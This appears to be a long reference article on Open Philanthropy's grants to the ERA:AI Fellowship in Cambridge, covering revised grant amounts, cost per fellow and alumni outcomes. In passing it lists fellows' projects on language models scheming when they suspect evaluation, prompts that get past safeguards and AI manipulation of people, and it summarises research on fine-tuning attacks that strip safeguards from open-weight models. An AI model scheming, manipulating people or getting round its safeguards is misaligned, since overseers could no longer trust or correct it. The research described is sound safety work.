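# Funding of the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, 2024–2025

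## ERA before 2024 and its decision to work only on AI

The ERA:AI Fellowship is a research programme in Cambridge, England, for people near the start of a career in AI safety or AI governance. Fellows spend a few weeks there on a research project, with a stipend, an experienced researcher as mentor and a research manager who keeps the work on track. ERA, the small organisation that runs the programme, got its known large grants from one American grantmaker, Open Philanthropy. Until 2023 the fellowship covered existential risks in general, meaning risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. These included engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change as well as AI. From 2024 ERA took only AI projects.

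### From CERI to ERA

The fellowship began inside the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), a University of Cambridge project founded in April 2021 by Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College. A different donor funded the first summer: the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which gave $50,450 to pay ten fellows. The fund supports projects that help the effective altruism movement grow, and the movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In the fund's grant report, *May-August 2021*, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) argued from their impressions of similar programmes elsewhere that such summers let people test whether research suits them.

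In the same report, the fund's managers described a tentative policy of not supporting, by default, organisations that already had Open Philanthropy money and planned to ask for more, though they allowed exceptions. Once Open Philanthropy began funding CERI, this policy gave the fund, the fellowship's first donor, a continuing reason not to donate again.

In March 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $509,543 for CERI's summer research programme. The 2022 fellowship lasted ten weeks, and more than 60% of the fellows were undergraduates.

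In December 2022 ERA announced its split from CERI, which had become an umbrella for several projects. Students ran some of these alone, while others, including the fellowship, also had full-time organisers. CERI would go back to being a student group, and a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance, would take over the fellowship. The new name was chosen partly because people confused CERI with CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. One commenter thought it a mistake to give up the prestige of "Cambridge". The reply was that the new name left the organisers freer to change direction later, for instance by running a programme in another city. Fifteen months later, they decided to work only on AI.

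### The grantmaker and the fiscal sponsor

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, investigates possible grants and recommends them to donors, chiefly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its notices therefore describe grants as "recommended", and the same grants appear in Good Ventures' records. Open Philanthropy's grants have totalled over $4 billion since 2014, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that compiles material from elsewhere.

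The ERA grants belong to what Open Philanthropy calls capacity building, which means increasing the number and skill of people who work on a problem rather than funding particular research. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub* grant, for example, went to a neighbouring network of students and professionals for events, fellowships, retreats and salaries. CERI's 2022 grant came out of a call for projects that would enlarge the community of people who want to improve the long-term future. By this standard, a fellow who publishes nothing but goes on to a useful career is a success, so the fellows' later careers are a better test of the grants than their papers.

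ERA also needed an organisation to receive its money. New projects usually have no charity of their own, but they can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers funds for them. In 2023 ERA's sponsor was Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit that sponsored six other projects that year. For a fee, it shares its tax-exempt status with a project and can receive its grants, keep its accounts, employ its staff and apply for their visas. The founders keep control of what the project does. Shiralkar said the arrangement freed her team to run 34 events and meet every fellow weekly, but Rethink Priorities printed her praise in a call for new clients, so it is not a neutral review.

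A sponsor's accounts cover many projects at once, so the donors' grant notices are the clearest public record of what ERA received in these years, and those notices change.

### Two grants and a total that is too high

Open Philanthropy now lists its January 2023 grant to ERA as £661,720 (about $822,620), an amount it says it updated in April 2025. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* record has the same figures. This grant and the March 2022 grant total $1,332,163.

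A user-maintained page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, gives a higher figure. The page, *Existential Risk Alliance*, put ERA's total from Open Philanthropy at approximately $1,750,000 as of December 2023. The footnote to that figure cites only the 2022 and 2023 grants.

In May 2024, Open Philanthropy's grant notice still listed the January 2023 grant at £815,760 (about $1,014,116).

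| | January 2023 grant as revised | January 2023 grant as first published |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 grant | $509,543 | $509,543 |
| January 2023 grant | $822,620 | $1,014,116 |
| Sum of the two | $1,332,163 | $1,523,659 |
| Shortfall against $1,750,000 | about $418,000 | about $226,000 |

So the revision explains a little under half of the gap. The rest goes back to July 2022, when the EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* page gave CERI's funding from Open Philanthropy as "nearly $750,000", some $240,000 more than the one grant on record. Adding the 2023 grant, as first published, to that figure gives about $1.76 million, which is probably how someone arrived at the later total.

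The source of the extra $240,000 is unclear. Open Philanthropy may have made a second grant to CERI in 2022, or it may have reduced the March 2022 grant after the Forum's editors had copied down a larger figure. Any reduction happened before May 2024, because Good Ventures already listed the grant at $509,543 by then. A later grant to the CERI student group is too small to explain the difference. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative* record dates that grant to December 2023 and lists it as $50,006 in one place and about $31,263 in another.

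ERA's own grant fell by £154,040, or 19%. Exchange rates don't explain the cut, because both versions convert pounds to dollars at the same rate. Open Philanthropy gave no reason. Since the change came long after the summer of 2023, unspent money is an obvious possible explanation, but this is a guess. The amounts of two other Cambridge grants, to the AI Safety Hub and the CERI student group, were also updated during 2025, so a revision does not necessarily mean there was trouble at ERA.

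### The last cohort with a broad remit

The 2023 fellowship ran for eight weeks, from 3 July to 25 August. Trinity College, Cambridge, reported in *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* that there were 31 fellows, from more than 600 applicants, and seven research managers, and that Open Philanthropy was the funder. The article's text gives the date only as "this summer", but the caption to its group photograph shows that the year was 2023.

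ERA's own retrospective mentions bringing 24 researchers together, in a passage about networking. It also mentions remote fellows, who might account for the difference, but Trinity said all 31 fellows were coming to Cambridge. The difference of seven equals the number of research managers, so Trinity may have counted staff as fellows, though this could be a coincidence. Trinity's figure is the better one to use until ERA publishes a list, because it is a direct count of fellows and ERA's is a passing remark.

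Dividing the £661,720 grant by 31 fellows gives about £21,300 each, but this figure does not measure the cost of a fellow. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, listed a stipend of £4,800 plus travel, visas, accommodation and food during working hours. Thirty-one stipends come to £148,800, less than a quarter of the grant.

Some of the remainder went to staff. ERA advertised for "cause area leads", part-time staff for its main research fields, at £25 an hour. The role was about ten hours a week from February to June and, for those who came in person, fifteen a week over the summer, or roughly £8,000 per lead before travel, lodging and meals. ERA also had to pay its core team and its fiscal sponsor's fee. Without a budget, it is unknown how much each of these cost, whether the grant paid for anything outside that summer, or whether another donor contributed.

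The ratio also depends on the records used. It rises to about £26,300 with the grant as first published, and to about £27,600 with the revised grant and 24 fellows. It is adequate for a rough comparison between years if each year's calculation uses the same kind of figure.

ERA designed its 2023 programme to cover several fields. Its list of that summer's sessions has 33 entries, eight of them labelled as AI. The others include talks on nuclear negotiation, climate change and collapse, biosecurity careers and how to write a literature review. Almost every event drew people from several fields, and many fellows rated contact with one another as the most important part of the summer. Six months after publishing these details, ERA narrowed the programme to AI.

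### The case for AI alone

ERA opened applications for the first ERA:AI Fellowship in March 2024. In a note at the end of the announcement, ERA explained that earlier years had covered other existential risks and that it was now putting its resources into AI, "an increasingly capable emerging technology". It referred people with other interests to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago.

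Moritz von Knebel, who had managed ERA's research on AI governance and was briefly its associate director, asked in the comments on the EA Forum why ERA was now excluding every other risk if AI had already fitted that description in 2023.

ERA gave two reasons for working only on AI. The first was that Cambridge has an unusually strong AI research community, and ERA had partnered with parts of it: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Krueger AI Safety Lab and AI researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). ERA's office also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which made mentors and research managers easier to find. The second reason, which ERA called more crucial, was what its alumni had gone on to do. Four of the six alumni stories on its website were about fellows who had continued working on AI safety after the programme. ERA took this as a sign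 that young researchers can make progress more easily in AI organisations than in older fields such as nuclear or climate policy. It added that other existential risks were no less important and that the choice reflected only its own strengths.

The argument from location is a weak answer to von Knebel's question. As he pointed out, most of these institutions had been in Cambridge for years, and CSER, which studies the whole range of risks, is as good a reason to stay broad as to narrow. A strong local AI community shows that an AI fellowship can work in Cambridge, but not that ERA should drop its biosecurity fellows. A second former member of staff, who had managed the climate change research, thought that London might suit AI governance better and that Cambridge's advantage over other places was the mixing of fields. The 2023 retrospective partly supports this, although ERA had no AI-only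 summer for comparison.

The alumni evidence has worse problems. ERA conceded the main one when it wrote that the record "says little about fellows from other cause areas", since a decision to drop those areas requires comparing their fellows with those in AI. The six stories were chosen for a website and are not a representative sample. And if success is measured by work on AI safety, fellows who came to study AI safety will tend to do well.

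Von Knebel, who said he was very proud of the AI fellows he had managed, added that they were more numerous than the others and, as he remembered it, considerably more senior, some with years of work experience. The climate manager supplied some numbers. ERA and CERI had only ever had seven climate fellows, five of them in 2023, and of those five perhaps three had been free to take a job for more than three months. In one of the non-AI fields, 75% of the 2022 fellows had since found jobs or PhD places on existential risk from AI, about as good a rate, he thought, as the AI fellows of that year had managed. (With groups this small, 75% may mean three people out of four.)

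A better argument for the switch came from the climate manager rather than from ERA. Junior people can find jobs in AI safety much more easily than in other fields that bear clearly on existential risk, so a programme that exists to start careers will start more of them in AI. He mostly accepted this argument, but he was unsure what fellows would have done without the programme. Some AI fellows might have got the same jobs anyway, whereas fellows from other fields often arrived with less interest in existential risk, so the summer may have changed their plans more. What matters most for a capacity-building grant is how much the fellowship changed people's careers, and a list of successful alumni doesn't show what they would have done without it. ERA did not reply to either critic in the thread.

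ERA did not mention money either. Its next grant was £809,000, as first published. Good Ventures' record of that grant, *Existential Risk Alliance*, is dated January 2024 and describes a fellowship on risks from advanced AI, so ERA had probably decided on the change about two months before it told applicants. Neither ERA nor Open Philanthropy has said whether ERA proposed the change or Open Philanthropy encouraged it.

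## Summer 2024: the first AI-only cohort, its grant and its alumni

Public records give different amounts for the grant for ERA's first AI-only summer. Open Philanthropy listed it as £809,000, or "approximately $832,814 at the time of conversion". Good Ventures has the same sentence with a different dollar figure, $1,015,101. A third-party site that copies grant notices has a later version, which lists £611,738 (about $767,585) and includes a note that the amount changed in April 2025.

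| Version | Pounds | Dollars | Dollars per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's notice | £809,000 | $832,814 | 1.03 |
| Good Ventures' record | £809,000 | $1,015,101 | 1.25 |
| Later version, from the third-party site | £611,738 | $767,585 | 1.25 |

Sterling was never near $1.03 in 2024, so $832,814 can't be an ordinary conversion of £809,000. At the rate in the other two rows, $832,814 would be about £663,700. Perhaps Open Philanthropy cut the grant in two steps and updated only the dollar figure the first time, but the mismatch could equally be some other error.

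The £611,738 figure comes from a copy rather than from Open Philanthropy's own site, which makes it less certain, but it is probably genuine. Converting it at Good Ventures' rate gives $767,585 to within a dollar, which would be unlikely if the figure were a typing error, and Open Philanthropy updated ERA's 2023 grant in the same month. If the figure is right, the grant shrank by £197,262, or 24%, and Open Philanthropy has given no reason.

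The grant's date is uncertain too. Good Ventures dates the award to January 2024, but Open Philanthropy, in its notice of ERA's 2025 grant, refers to "our April 2024 support". ERA opened applications in March and closed them on 5 April, so if the later date is right, it was recruiting before the grant was final. January seems likelier for the decision, and April may be when the grant was paid or announced. But the inference that ERA had settled on AI two months before telling applicants depends on the January date.

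### What ERA offered

ERA suggested projects under four headings from a 2023 overview by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit: malicious use, an AI race, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that go rogue. Anyone aged 18 or over could apply. Applicants answered short essay questions, which ERA expected to take about two hours, and the best applicants had a short interview. ERA aimed to make final offers around the end of April and then find each fellow a mentor before the summer.

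The fellowship ran for eight weeks, from 1 July to 23 August 2024. ERA offered a pro rata salary of £34,125 a year, or about £5,250 for the eight weeks, compared with £4,800 the summer before. It also offered free housing at Emmanuel College, meals during working hours, travel costs, help with visas and a desk in its office in central Cambridge. It would give extra money "in special cases" to help a fellow change career.

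Fellows received housing in 2024 but now find their own, and ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the stipend takes housing costs into account. ERA's *About the Fellowship* gives the stipend as £10,000 for ten weeks, or £1,000 a week, compared with about £656 a week in 2024. If the whole difference were rent, the 2024 housing would have been worth about £2,750 per fellow. This is a rough estimate, since some of the increase may be better pay.

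### Who the fellows were

ERA's *Our Fellows* page lists 28 people without giving a year, but they are clearly the 2024 cohort. ERA describes nine of them as 2024 fellows in a list of their publications, and a tenth, Carson Ezell, beside a testimonial. The 2025 cohort has a separate page, *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*. The 2024 list may leave out anyone who dropped out or preferred not to appear, but 28 is a direct count, and Trinity College gave a similar figure, 31, for 2023.

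ERA divided the fellows into three tracks:

| Track | Fellows | Example of a project |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 8 | Whether language models scheme when they get hints that someone is evaluating them |
| Technical AI governance | 11 | How to secure AI data centres against attacks by states |
| AI governance | 9 | How hosting platforms could make open-source AI models safer |

Technical AI governance, the largest track, is technical work that helps check and enforce rules on AI. ERA seems to have used the label loosely, because the track also included a project on AI and biosecurity in the Global South and a study of experts' views on AI safety. Three of the nine fellows in the governance track worked on legal liability, meaning who should pay, and how much, when an advanced AI system causes harm.

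Eighteen of the cohort's 28 biographies describe fellows who were partway through a degree or about to start another, from undergraduates to a third-year doctoral student. Someone with two years of a degree left can't take a full-time job in September. The other ten fellows included a physicist with a new PhD and Arturs Kanepajs, who had worked in finance for more than a decade and had moved towards AI governance only the year before.

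### The grant per fellow

| | As revised | As first published |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | £611,738 | £809,000 |
| Grant per fellow | about £21,800 | about £28,900 |
| Stipends for 28 fellows | £147,000 | £147,000 |
| Stipends as a share of the grant | 24% | 18% |

The grant per fellow was about £21,300 in 2023. It hardly changed in 2024 according to the revised figures, but rose by about 10% according to the figures first published. Under either set of figures, at least three quarters of the money went on something other than stipends or remained unspent.

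ERA has not published a budget, but its later job advertisements give some idea of staff costs. In ERA's *Join the Team* (2025), research managers earn £62,000 to £75,000 a year, pro rata, on six-month contracts, and each looks after up to 15 fellows. A cohort of 28 would need two managers, who would cost £62,000 to £75,000 in total if both worked full time for their six months. A programme manager and an operations associate, employed for a full year, would add roughly £85,000 to £115,000. Housing would add £77,000, based on the rough figure above.

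These items come to between £225,000 and £267,000. The revised grant leaves about £465,000 after stipends, so at least £198,000 would remain for meals, travel, visas, ERA's leadership, employment taxes and any fee to a fiscal sponsor. That doesn't look extravagant, but the salary figures are from the following year, and ERA may have had a smaller or cheaper team in 2024.

The grant may also not have covered the full cost. ERA worked from the Meridian Office, a shared space in Cambridge, and Open Philanthropy separately recommended £717,807 over three years for Meridian's events, fellowships, office expenses and staff. It is unclear whether any of that money was available in summer 2024. If it was and it kept ERA's rent down, Open Philanthropy spent more per fellow than the grant divided by the number of fellows. Any contribution from another donor would also raise the cost per fellow.

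### Where the fellows went

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 former fellows and the organisations where they work. Nine of them were in the 2024 cohort.

| Fellow | Around the time of the fellowship | Where ERA now lists them |
|---|---|---|
| Alejandro Ortega | About to start a six-month placement at Apollo | Apollo Research |
| Carson Ezell | Harvard undergraduate | Harvard University |
| Duncan McClements | Cambridge economics student | Inference Magazine |
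| Edward Kembery | Had a Cambridge MPhil in AI and ethics | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Einar Urdshals | Had just finished a PhD in theoretical physics | Timaeus |
| Jack Miller | Undergraduate at the Australian National University | Entrepreneur First |
| Jai Patel | Had a Cambridge MPhil; "currently works" with the UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute |
| Pauline Kuss | Doctoral student in Berlin | Institute for Law & AI |
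| Tom Reed | Researcher in technical governance | UK AI Security Institute |

ERA, not the employers, is the source for all of these posts. The fellows in these posts make up 32% of the cohort, but three of them are weak evidence that the fellowship made a difference. Ezell was already at Harvard and had been a fellow in 2022. Ortega had arranged his placement at Apollo, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, before ERA wrote his biography, although the fellowship may have helped him to stay on there. Patel's case is unclear. Either he was already at the institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, when the fellowship began, or ERA updated his biography later.

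That leaves six people, about a fifth of the cohort. Urdshals is the most persuasive case. He spent the summer studying singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn, and then joined Timaeus, a research group that specialises in it. Even he had done some AI safety research at another programme, AI Safety Camp, before coming to Cambridge. Kembery's project was about who should have access to advanced models, and the Centre for the Governance of AI is a natural place to continue it. McClements's post at a magazine and Miller's at a programme for founding companies are harder to classify without knowing what they do there.

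Fellows who were free to take a job were also more likely to be on the list. Five of the ten who had finished studying are on it, compared with four of the eighteen students. Several of the missing students had plans that would keep them off any list of jobs. Nathalie Kirch was about to begin a PhD at King's College London, and two others were going on to master's degrees at MIT. Some of the 19 absent fellows may well end up in AI safety, so the proportion on the page is more useful as a minimum than as a success rate.

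ERA's list of selected research includes seven papers by nine fellows from 2024, on subjects such as verifying international AI agreements and how prompts get past a model's safeguards. Only three of the nine, Kembery, Miller and Reed, are also on the alumni page, so 15 of the 28 fellows have a listed post, a listed paper or both. Four of the papers have two fellows as authors, and in three of those the two came from different tracks. Former staff had worried that an AI-only programme would lose the benefits of mixing fields. Some mixing evidently continued, but between related specialisms rather than between fields as different as AI and climate change.

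### How far to trust the alumni page

ERA describes the 27 as a selection of alumni "actively working on mitigating risks from frontier AI", so the list doesn't show what share of all alumni do such work. The only total on the page is "200+ fellows" across all of ERA's programmes. It is unclear whom ERA counts as a fellow here, because in autumn 2025 it said it had supported "over 120" researchers, including people it had reached through conferences.

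The list covers several years but does not give a year for each person. Only comparing it with the cohort list shows that two thirds of the names come from outside the 2024 cohort. One is Moritz von Knebel, the former research manager who criticised ERA's use of alumni outcomes in 2024. His later career presumably owes something to his work at ERA, as well as to any time he spent there as a fellow. Another is Catherine Brewer, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

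Parts of the page are out of date. ERA lists Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but its profile of her on the same page says she works at Microsoft. An older version of the profile also placed her at the Centre, so ERA seems to have updated the profile but not the list. Any of the nine 2024 fellows could also have left the jobs listed for them.

The testimonials are no better a guide to what the fellows would have done without the programme. Six of the twelve are by 2024 fellows, one of whom also attended in 2022. These fellows praise the mentoring, the other fellows and the chance to try a new research area. One writes that the programme "unlocked exciting career opportunities", but none goes as far as the 2023 fellow who thought it "highly likely" that they would not have their current job without ERA. ERA's former climate research manager argued that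 AI fellows might have found their jobs anyway. He offered anecdotal evidence, saying he knew of something similar happening with a few rejected applicants.

When ERA published six alumni profiles in 2023, it wrote that it was conducting a separate impact evaluation in-house and "might publish it in the future". It added that it would have to keep tracking alumni's careers before it could draw valid conclusions about the programme's effect. ERA does not seem to have published the evaluation. In its autumn 2025 job advertisements, it claimed "high counterfactual impact" on researchers' careers, meaning that those careers would have gone differently without it, but gave no figures. One advertisement was for a programme manager who would, among other duties, "develop and implement impact assessment frameworks".

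ERA could do a modest version of this without much of a framework, by publishing the current occupations of all 28 fellows, including those who left the field, alongside those of the applicants it interviewed for the same summer and turned down. The two groups would not be perfectly comparable, because ERA presumably picked the people it thought most promising, but the comparison would at least include people who did not receive the fellowship.

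## 2025: a larger grant for two fellowships and a conference

ERA's next grant was much larger. Open Philanthropy recommended £1,876,458 (about $2,344,072) for two research fellowships on reducing risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. It gave no date and did not say how much was for each.

The grant is about three times the revised 2024 grant of £611,738, and the two total £2,488,196. But there is no sign that Open Philanthropy has revised the 2025 figure, which is 2.3 times the £809,000 first published for 2024. ERA's two previous grants were cut by 19% and 24%. Similar cuts would reduce the 2025 grant to between £1.4 million and £1.5 million.

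A secondary record dates the grant to January 2025. Open Philanthropy has not confirmed that date, but two details make it reasonable to use. Open Philanthropy's list of grants seems to run roughly from newest to oldest, and this grant, titled "AI Fellowships (2025)", appears just above several with 2024 in their titles. Open Philanthropy also converted the grant at about $1.25 to the pound, which was close to the market rate in January 2025. By that summer, the pound was worth about $1.35.

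### What the money was for

One of the two fellowships was almost certainly the summer programme, which ran from 29 June to 24 August 2025. ERA offered the same pay and housing as in 2024. Applicants had two interviews instead of one.

The other was probably the winter programme. The listing *Fellowship (Winter 2026)* gives its dates as 2 February to 27 March 2026. *The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a notice from Mansoura University in Egypt, lists the same pay and free housing as for summer 2025. However, when ERA advertised for winter staff in September 2025, it was also hiring for a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity, planned for January 2026. "Risks from advanced AI" describes the general winter programme better, but it could also cover the use of AI to make biological weapons. Neither ERA nor Open Philanthropy has publicly connected the grant with either programme.

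The conference was presumably the Technical AI Governance Forum, which ERA dated Saturday 16 August 2025, eight days before the summer fellowship ended. In its answers to applicants, ERA tells them about "a full 2-day technical AI governance conference in London", which is probably the same event. ERA mentioned only one such forum when it summed up 2025 for job applicants, and 16 August could have been the first day of a weekend conference. But ERA has updated its answers since then, and it now has an events associate whose job includes helping to run the forum, so the London conference could be a later one. ERA did not say where the August event took place.

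### The grant per fellow

ERA's list of summer 2025 fellows has 30 names. The grant also covered a conference and a fellowship run by someone else, so dividing all of it by 30 overstates the cost of each summer fellow. The result is about £62,500, nearly three times the revised figure for 2024.

ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists 26 people, which allows a better estimate. If the grant paid for both cohorts, it funded 56 fellows.

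| Calculation | Per fellow |
|---|---|
| Whole grant, 30 summer fellows | about £62,500 |
| Whole grant, 56 summer and winter fellows | about £33,500 |
| Grant less £250,000 for the conference, 56 fellows | about £29,000 |

The £250,000 is an assumed figure and a generous one for a two-day event, so the fellowships probably cost between £29,000 and £33,500 per fellow. The 2024 grant as first published came to £28,900 per fellow. A second cohort and a conference can therefore account for most of the increase, without a large rise in the cost per fellow.

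Stipends also make up a similar share of both grants. At £5,250 each, 56 stipends come to £294,000, or 16% of the 2025 grant, compared with 18% of the 2024 grant as first published. These calculations depend on the winter programme being the second fellowship. If the second was the biosecurity fellowship, there is no public list of fellows to count.

### The summer 2025 fellows

ERA put nine of the 30 fellows in technical AI safety, nine in technical AI governance and 12 in AI governance, which replaced technical governance as the largest track. Four of the 12 governance fellows worked on Chinese institutions, negotiations between the US and China, or China's attempts to build its own chipmaking machines. Other projects included a study of how well language models can manipulate people and a benchmark for breaches of American housing law.

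ERA's programme is for people early in their careers, but some fellows in this cohort were early only in their AI safety careers. Gökhan Önel had spent 13 years at Meta and had led its data analytics for legal and regulatory work. Shefali Agrawal had been an American diplomat in Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Tajikistan. Christina Krawec had worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Department of Defense, and came to study whether the agency's verification methods could be used for AI. At least three fellows were undergraduates, one of whom had just finished his first year at Oxford.

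Twelve of the 30 biographies clearly describe someone who was partway through a degree or about to start one, and two more are ambiguous. In 2024, 18 of 28 did. The rules on who could apply had not changed, so either the mix of applicants changed or ERA chose differently.

An older cohort suits a capacity-building grant because more of its members are free to take a job when the summer ends. Someone who leaves a long career in another field has also clearly changed direction, while a student might have gone into AI safety anyway.

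Some were already in the field, however. Chris Leong was a long-standing member of the AI safety community who had run a fellowship in Sydney and taken part in several other programmes. Gatlen Culp was a contractor for METR, which evaluates AI models. ERA did not bring them into the field, though it may have helped them do better work.

### Where they went next

There is no full list of the 2025 fellows' later jobs. ERA's alumni page lists 27 people, none of them 2025 fellows, and in December 2025 ERA's showcase of fellows' research ended with the 2024 cohort. Other pages show what five of the 30 fellows did next.

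| Fellow | Before or during the fellowship | Later post |
|---|---|---|
| Jake Charnock | Had a Cambridge MPhil in AI ethics | Research manager, ERA |
| Christina Krawec | Ran a satellite imagery consultancy | Research manager, ERA |
| Jacob Schaal | Finishing an economics master's at the LSE | Research manager, ERA |
| Kyle O'Brien | Former Microsoft engineer | Geodesic Research |
| Puria Radmard | Cambridge PhD student | Co-founder, Geodesic Research |

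Three of the five went to work for ERA, as did Jacob Davies, a winter 2026 fellow, so four of the seven research managers on the AI fellowship are former fellows. This is a reasonable use of a grant for capacity building, since each manager can supervise more than a dozen fellows in a cohort. But a job at ERA is weaker evidence of the fellows' quality than a job elsewhere would be, because ERA is judging its own training. Charnock at least has an outside credential, as he was also a fellow at MATS, a larger programme for AI safety researchers.

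Geodesic Research is a non-profit in Cambridge that studies how the data used in a model's initial training affects its safety. Radmard and Cameron Tice, a former ERA research manager, founded it in July 2025, in the middle of the fellowship. In an appeal for $450,000 to cover six months' costs, Geodesic Research wrote that O'Brien had joined "through the ERA fellowship".

ERA can fairly claim to have helped put this team together, but Radmard was already leading a research group with money from the UK AI Security Institute when he arrived as a fellow. Geodesic lists two earlier grants to him and Tice, $124,660 from the institute and $210,000 from Open Philanthropy, along with about $500,000 worth of computing time from the institute. So Open Philanthropy paid for part of Geodesic's beginnings both directly and through ERA, and it is hard to say which grant deserves the credit. Nathaniel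 Mitrani moved in the other direction, from an internship at Geodesic to a winter 2026 fellowship at ERA.

### An example: "Deep Ignorance"

O'Brien is also the lead author of the best-documented research by anyone in the cohort. It concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers usually add safeguards to a model late in its training, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by suppressing dangerous knowledge. Someone with a copy can typically undo these safeguards with a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried keeping the dangerous material out of the training data.

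The team used biology texts that are fairly harmless but stand in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. A filter flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of keywords, which was about 8% of the main training data. The strict version removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering, and attacked them by training them further on the kind of text the filter had removed.

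The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as the existing safeguards did. The team found no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

There are some important limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it, for instance through a web search. A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped with this, but no defence survived when the attackers combined further training with supplied information. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge and not for general tendencies such as toxic language. The models were weak for their size, and the tests were based on multiple-choice questions. (On the original test, always picking the longest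 answer scored 46%, so the team made harder versions.)

Ten thousand steps is also not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and an attacker who can manage that can probably keep going. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the real obstacle would be finding good training data, since the dataset and tests they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make. They add that nobody knows how much effort a truly dangerous dataset would take, or how well it would work.

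How much of this can ERA claim? Several other organisations contributed more:

- EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, where O'Brien worked on the paper. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea.
- The UK AI Security Institute, where Stephen Casper led the attacks and the comparison with other safeguards.
- CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which donated the processors used to develop the filters.
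- The organisations behind Isambard, a British computing cluster that ran the tampering experiments.

According to the paper's acknowledgements, O'Brien was "partially supported financially" by the ERA fellowship. This support seems to have come late in the work, since the paper appeared in August 2025, within weeks of the fellowship's start, and ERA's biography of O'Brien describes the contract with EleutherAI and the institute as already finished. O'Brien's listed project at ERA was a different one, on making models forget material during training.

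ERA quotes an anonymous 2025 fellow as saying that it had a "big counterfactual impact on Deep Ignorance and our dissemination strategy". The fellow must be O'Brien, since no one else in the cohort is an author of the paper. The fellow says that advice from a research manager, speakers and other fellows led to a focus on bringing the work to the attention of people at frontier AI companies. The paper's acknowledgements partly support this, since they thank five other 2025 fellows and two former ERA research managers for discussions. They also thank Jai Patel, a 2024 fellow, for coordinating the work between EleutherAI and the institute.

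ERA provided some of O'Brien's pay near the end of the work on the paper and had some influence on who heard about the results, but it can't take credit for the idea or most of the work. O'Brien's move to Geodesic is a better argument for the fellowship than the paper is, because Geodesic itself credits ERA. O'Brien was still building Geodesic in 2026.

### The programme in 2026

The winter 2026 cohort included a former investigative journalist, a hospital doctor with a PhD in neuroscience and a financial services lawyer. It also included Nicholas Spragg, who worked on safeguards at Anthropic, and Shannon Yang, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute. If ERA's alumni page lists either of them with the same employer, that will not count as a placement.

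ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 fellows: seven in technical safety, eight in technical governance and nine in governance. The programme had grown from eight weeks to ten, and *ERA*, a notice from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3, gives its dates as 6 July to 11 September. ERA has scheduled the next programme, also ten weeks long, for 18 January to 26 March 2027, and plans to take 30 to 35 fellows, each on the current £10,000 stipend.

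ERA also offers its best fellows full-time, funded positions as Research Scholars for six months or more. It has not published the pay. At the fellowship's rate of £1,000 a week, six months would cost about £26,000, not much less than the estimated cost of a fellowship place in 2025. The extension gives fellows time to finish work that doesn't fit into ten weeks, but it also means some of them will have jobs after the fellowship because ERA is paying for them.

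### Does "200+ fellows" add up?

Most of the cohorts behind ERA's total of more than 200 have a published size, or something close to one.

| Cohort | Fellows | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10 | Places the first grant was meant to pay for |
| 2022 | unknown | |
| 2023 | 31 | Trinity College; ERA's own remark suggests 24 |
| 2024 | 28 | ERA's list |
| Summer 2025 | 30 | ERA's list |
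| Winter 2026 | 26 | ERA's list |
| Summer 2026 | 24 | ERA's list |
| Total without 2022 | 149 | |

Another 51 or more people must come from the 2022 cohort and ERA's other programmes. Without 2022, the cohorts up to autumn 2025 add up to 99 people. ERA gave its total at that time as "over 120", which would fit a 2022 cohort of about 20. The 50 fellows from 2026 bring the total to about 170. The remaining 30 or so could be from the AI and biosecurity fellowship and from FASR, a newer residency on AI security and hardware, but ERA has not published the size of either.

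The claim is therefore plausible, but its figure is not the number of people who have done the AI fellowship. ERA's lists show 108 places since it narrowed the programme in 2024.

### Who pays for the larger programme?

The 2025 grant is the latest publicly known grant to ERA, and it almost certainly does not cover everything ERA now does. Stipends for 30 to 35 fellows cost £300,000 to £350,000 per cohort, so two cohorts a year would cost £600,000 to £700,000 in stipends alone, about as much as the entire revised grant for 2024. ERA also lists 27 staff, including 16 research managers, though some may be part-time.

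Some of the 2025 money may have lasted longer than planned, especially if the conference was cheap. But ERA has probably received at least one more large grant, from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) or another donor.

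## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and other possible donors

Neither ERA nor CERI appears on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) list of grants, which runs from 2019 to 2026. SFF is an obvious place to look for another donor to ERA because it directs tens of millions of dollars a year to organisations concerned with the long-term future, many of which work on AI. Most of the money has come from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of CSER in Cambridge.

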